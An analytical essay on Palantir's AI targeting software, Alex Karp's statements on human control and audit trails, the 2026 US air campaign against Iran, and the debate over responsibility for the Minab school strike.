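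The military side has been less free to swap models. AIP's defence customers have relied on leading commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude. Fortune (2026) warned in March that if the Pentagon barred Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, Palantir would have to rebuild its platform around other models mid-contract, at considerable cost. NDTV, summarising a report by Wired, describes Claude as one of the models that AIP connects to defence data. It also describes a demonstration in which the chatbot suggests that the enemy could be an armoured battalion. This demonstration follows almost the same steps as the 2023 video and may be the same one.

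Palantir's wider military software, including the Maven Smart System used by the US military and NATO, can now automate more than the video showed. Company representatives told Janes in May 2026 that parts of it can run with a person approving the target and the system connecting sensor to weapon (Rozouvan, 2026, *Special Report*). In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet.

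## Karp on human control over decisions to strike

In February 2023, Karp said that when AI is used in targeting, someone must answer for a strike that goes wrong and investigators must be able to trace the data behind it. In Kyiv in May 2026, he added that people must be able to stop a strike until the last moment. The 2026 American air campaign against Iran, in which US forces relied heavily on Palantir's software, has tested these demands harder than anything known from Ukraine.

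### What Karp has asked for

Karp made his first demand at the Palo Alto event where he claimed that Palantir was responsible for most of Ukraine's targeting. Asked about generative AI, he said ethics had to come before the use of software that could act on its own. He then asked who is responsible if an algorithm generates a military decision "and it goes wrong". Dastin's report does not include an answer from him.

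Two weeks later, in The Hague, he said more specifically that companies like his must be able to explain and verify how customers have used their technology. His example was an AI-assisted decision to strike enemy soldiers near a school or hospital. He said the software should show which data sources and feeds went into the decision, so that someone can "take it apart" afterwards. According to Sterling and van den Berg, Karp wanted the law to require this, but thought it more important for purchasing rules to require it. Such rules could work quickly, since a ministry can refuse to buy software that keeps no audit trail. They would also suit Palantir, much as Sankar's advice to the Senate did.

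In May 2026 Karp told UNITED24 Media that a battlefield system has to show "who sees it under what context" and leave people able "up to the last moment to pull the plug". This is a weaker requirement than having a human in the loop, who must approve a strike before it happens, because it would allow a weapon that fires unless someone stops it. Karp was speaking loosely in an interview, though, and may have meant that people should approve strikes as well.

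### Why he opposes a halt

Karp gave his reasons at greater length in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a New York Times essay from July 2023 (Karp 2023). He compared the choice over advanced AI with the one the builders of the atomic bomb faced. He accepted that even the people who build language models do not know how or why they work, and that combining weapons with increasingly autonomous software "necessarily brings risks". He called for technical and legal guardrails on the ability of AI programs to connect themselves to other systems, such as power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. He also wanted operators and algorithms to collaborate more closely, so that the machine "remains subordinate to its creator".

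Karp did not propose a ban on autonomous weapons or name any decision that a person must make. "Creator" is an odd word for him to use, because in a war the officer using the machine needs to control it, and that officer did not create it.

Karp again rejected the pause in AI development, which more than 33,000 people had by then requested in an open letter. A halt was "misguided", he wrote, mainly because America's adversaries would carry on. He argued that democracies need hard power to prevail and that software will provide it in this century. He took the idea that the power to hurt is bargaining power from the economist Thomas Schelling, so a credible ability to strike can make negotiations work. He also suspected that some of those calling for restraint distrusted the public's ability to weigh the risks.

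The argument about rivals is strong against a pause in research, because a rival could use the pause to catch up. It is much weaker against requiring an officer to approve each strike, because a country can keep improving its models under that rule. The argument applies to this rule only when waiting for approval would mean losing the engagement, as it might for Ukraine's drone interceptors.

In a dispute in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute involved Palantir because the Pentagon mostly reached Claude through Palantir's software. In an interview reported by Mathews (2026) in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, Karp said he was "totally in favor" of limits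 on what domestic agencies can do with AI, and suggested that Silicon Valley form a consortium to set them. But he wanted the Pentagon to have "wide license". He would support "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build such systems, but he took it as a fact that they would.

Karp spoke to Mathews mostly about surveillance, and said the Pentagon had no plans to use these products for it at home. He said much less about autonomous weapons, the other half of Anthropic's refusal. At Palantir's conference that week he told the audience that, with the country at war, "We're not interested in debating", according to *At Palantir’s Developer Conference, AI Is Built to Win Wars*. None of this contradicts what he said in The Hague, since a military can have broad latitude and still keep a full record of what it does. But he seems more willing to accept rules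 about keeping records than rules about how a military uses AI.

### What a person can still stop

Palantir staff describe human control as something the customer adjusts. Polly Scully, who leads its UK defence business, told Rozouvan in May 2026 that a human remains in the loop but that, within the law, the system adapts to how far a military "wants to automate targeting". Another representative gave the example of a message sent over Link 16, a data network used by NATO aircraft, straight into a jet's fire-control computer. The pilot then only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

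That arrangement meets Karp's test, because a pilot who does not release the missile has pulled the plug. But the pilot also needs to know when to refuse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how Houston Cantwell was escorting an American convoy in Afghanistan in an F-16 in 2010 when gunmen opened fire on it from a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings. He could see through night-vision goggles that the fire was doing little damage, and he was worried about the people nearby, so he and his wingman held back. A gunship dealt with the gunmen 15 minutes later. A pilot who receives a finished target through a data link can also refuse to strike, but may have far less information to base that decision on.

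After disruptions to Starlink in Ukraine, Palantir's Louis Mosley said that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's version of the Maven Smart System (Fox and Lion, *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink*, 2026). That will reassure allies, but it also means only the customer can stop a system that is doing harm. Since Karp says Palantir has no access to Ukraine's targeting code, he cannot vouch for how late a Ukrainian officer can still call off a strike.

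### Maven in the war against Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to the armed forces, starting with the analysis of drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main partner. Officers now use a program called the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the program works in the Pentagon's public demonstrations.

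The steps are similar to those in the howitzer example. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts are responsible for confirming the labels. The program compares available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Officers previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

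Claude became available in Maven through AIP and expanded what the system can do. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can ask for lists of a given type of target, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000 staff. When the war against Iran began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

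A thousand targets a day averages one about every minute and a half, but that isn't how long an officer spent on each, since many teams would have worked at once and planners could have prepared targets beforehand. CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates to support this.

### Who answers for a mistake

Palantir's executives readily took credit for the campaign. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that Shyam Sankar told Bloomberg TV people would look back on it as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI. Mosley told the BBC that Maven had been "instrumental".

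The BBC also asked Mosley what would happen if Maven suggested a wrong target, perhaps a civilian one. He called the system a support tool and said that responsibility for using its output must always remain with the military. "There's always a human in the loop", he said, calling this "the current set-up". The interviewer then suggested that commanders short of time might order their officers to rubber-stamp the output. Mosley said that was a question for Palantir's customers. They decide who gets to make which decision, he said, and "that's not our role".

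Palantir's answer to the question Karp asked in Palo Alto is that the customer is responsible. There is a good case for this, since armed forces have a legal duty to verify their targets and few people would want a software company to decide what they may bomb. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) also holds the Pentagon responsible. She compares the Iranian case with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

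But the answer only works if the military accepts responsibility. When the BBC asked the Pentagon who would be accountable if something went wrong, it declined to comment, citing operational security. In Foreign Policy In Focus, the analyst Brian Hudson describes how each party can pass the blame. Palantir can say it supplies a platform, the Pentagon can say that software only supports decisions, and the operator can say that the data arrived already ranked.

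Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, had a different objection. She told the BBC that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification of targets", and that people who hand their critical thinking to software come to rely on it. Mosley replied that commanders were acting faster because Maven had made them more efficient. That answers the charge that Palantir rushes commanders, but not Schwarz's concern that they have too little time to check targets. An officer who saves three hours of gathering data with software can spend them checking the target or finding more targets. The pace in Iran suggests that much of the saved time went into finding more targets.

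### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other counts of the dead go as high as 175.

The building had once belonged to the military base next door. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that a fence had separated the building from the base by 2016, and that it had since gained public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the information to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

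In March, officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and attributed it to human error in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same from its own sources, and said the early speculation about AI was wrong.

Bloomberg published a fuller account in September, based on interviews with officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it in detail, but appeared in a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration. An analyst had noticed the changes to the building in 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Cuts ordered by Hegseth had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed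 the site. Michigan Public (2026) had reported in March that Hegseth had drastically scaled back the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent such accidents. Staff were using Maven to help draw up and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

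The accounts from March and September are more consistent than Erfan's headline suggests. The false label came from the military's records, so the officials were right about where the mistake began. If Bloomberg's sources are correct, Maven then put the mislabelled building on a list, and people who trusted the list failed to catch the mistake. "Human error" doesn't explain their failure to catch it very well, because the officers' confidence in the software contributed to it. However, the sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

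Minab closely resembles the example Karp gave in The Hague, so it is a good test of what an audit trail can do. After a strike, a trail can show where a label came from, how old it was, which model ranked the site and who approved it. Investigators had found the agency's false label within two weeks, although they did not yet understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command. But a trail covers only the data a system used. The analyst's 2019 note was kept elsewhere, and nothing in Maven's records would have led an investigator to it.

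An audit trail helps before a strike only if somebody reads it in time to act. American doctrine includes a step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that this step is optional.

Karp said that companies must be able to explain how their technology was used, but in March Palantir would not comment on whether its products had played any part in the Minab strike. It later told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Secrecy rules probably limit what Palantir can disclose. Only the customer can open the audit trail, and in July the Associated Press (2026) noted that more than 120 days had passed without the government releasing any findings or directly accepting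 blame. In the meantime, the audit trail does little for the families.

### Whether the software can spare civilians

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inaccuracies that human reviewers missed. The function could well save lives, though adding it is in some tension with the company's statement that finding such deficiencies is not its responsibility.

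Palantir already had a tool for a related problem. Palantir engineer Arnav Jagasia told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Collateral Concern Check searches for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian buildings within a distance of the proposed target that the customer chooses. It always checks the military's No Strike List of protected sites, and the customer decides what other data to search and how many times to run the check. Because the No Strike List can be out of date, Palantir wants to add phone locations, aid workers' reports and social media, which its AI tools can read faster than people. An officer confirms or rejects what the tools find.

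The school in Minab had a public website with photographs of its pupils, so a check of this kind might have saved it if Central Command had chosen to search such sources. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that works to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could improve militaries' record on such casualties. But she also sees a tension between its speed and the work of finding out who lives around a target.

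By November 2026 Palantir was emphasising civilian protection in its sales pitch. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked this to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. That challenge gives Palantir a motive to emphasise civilian protection, but it doesn't mean the tools fail to protect civilians.

The evidence from past use is discouraging but weak. Working with the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no sign that Maven had reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017:

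| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, which could explain much of this. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Palantir joined the project only after Google left, so the figures are weak evidence about the tools it sells now.

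Better detection may not be enough, as a case from Syria shows. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, but did not identify the people inside. The ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that it killed two farm labourers on their way home and that a third man lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

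Hudson wants Congress to adopt a "civilian stop rule". If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the system would be suspended in comparable missions while independent reviewers examined the data and the approvals. The government would also have to explain publicly what part the software had played. The rule would go further than Karp's plug, which stops only a single strike. Karp would probably object that rivals would not suspend their own systems.
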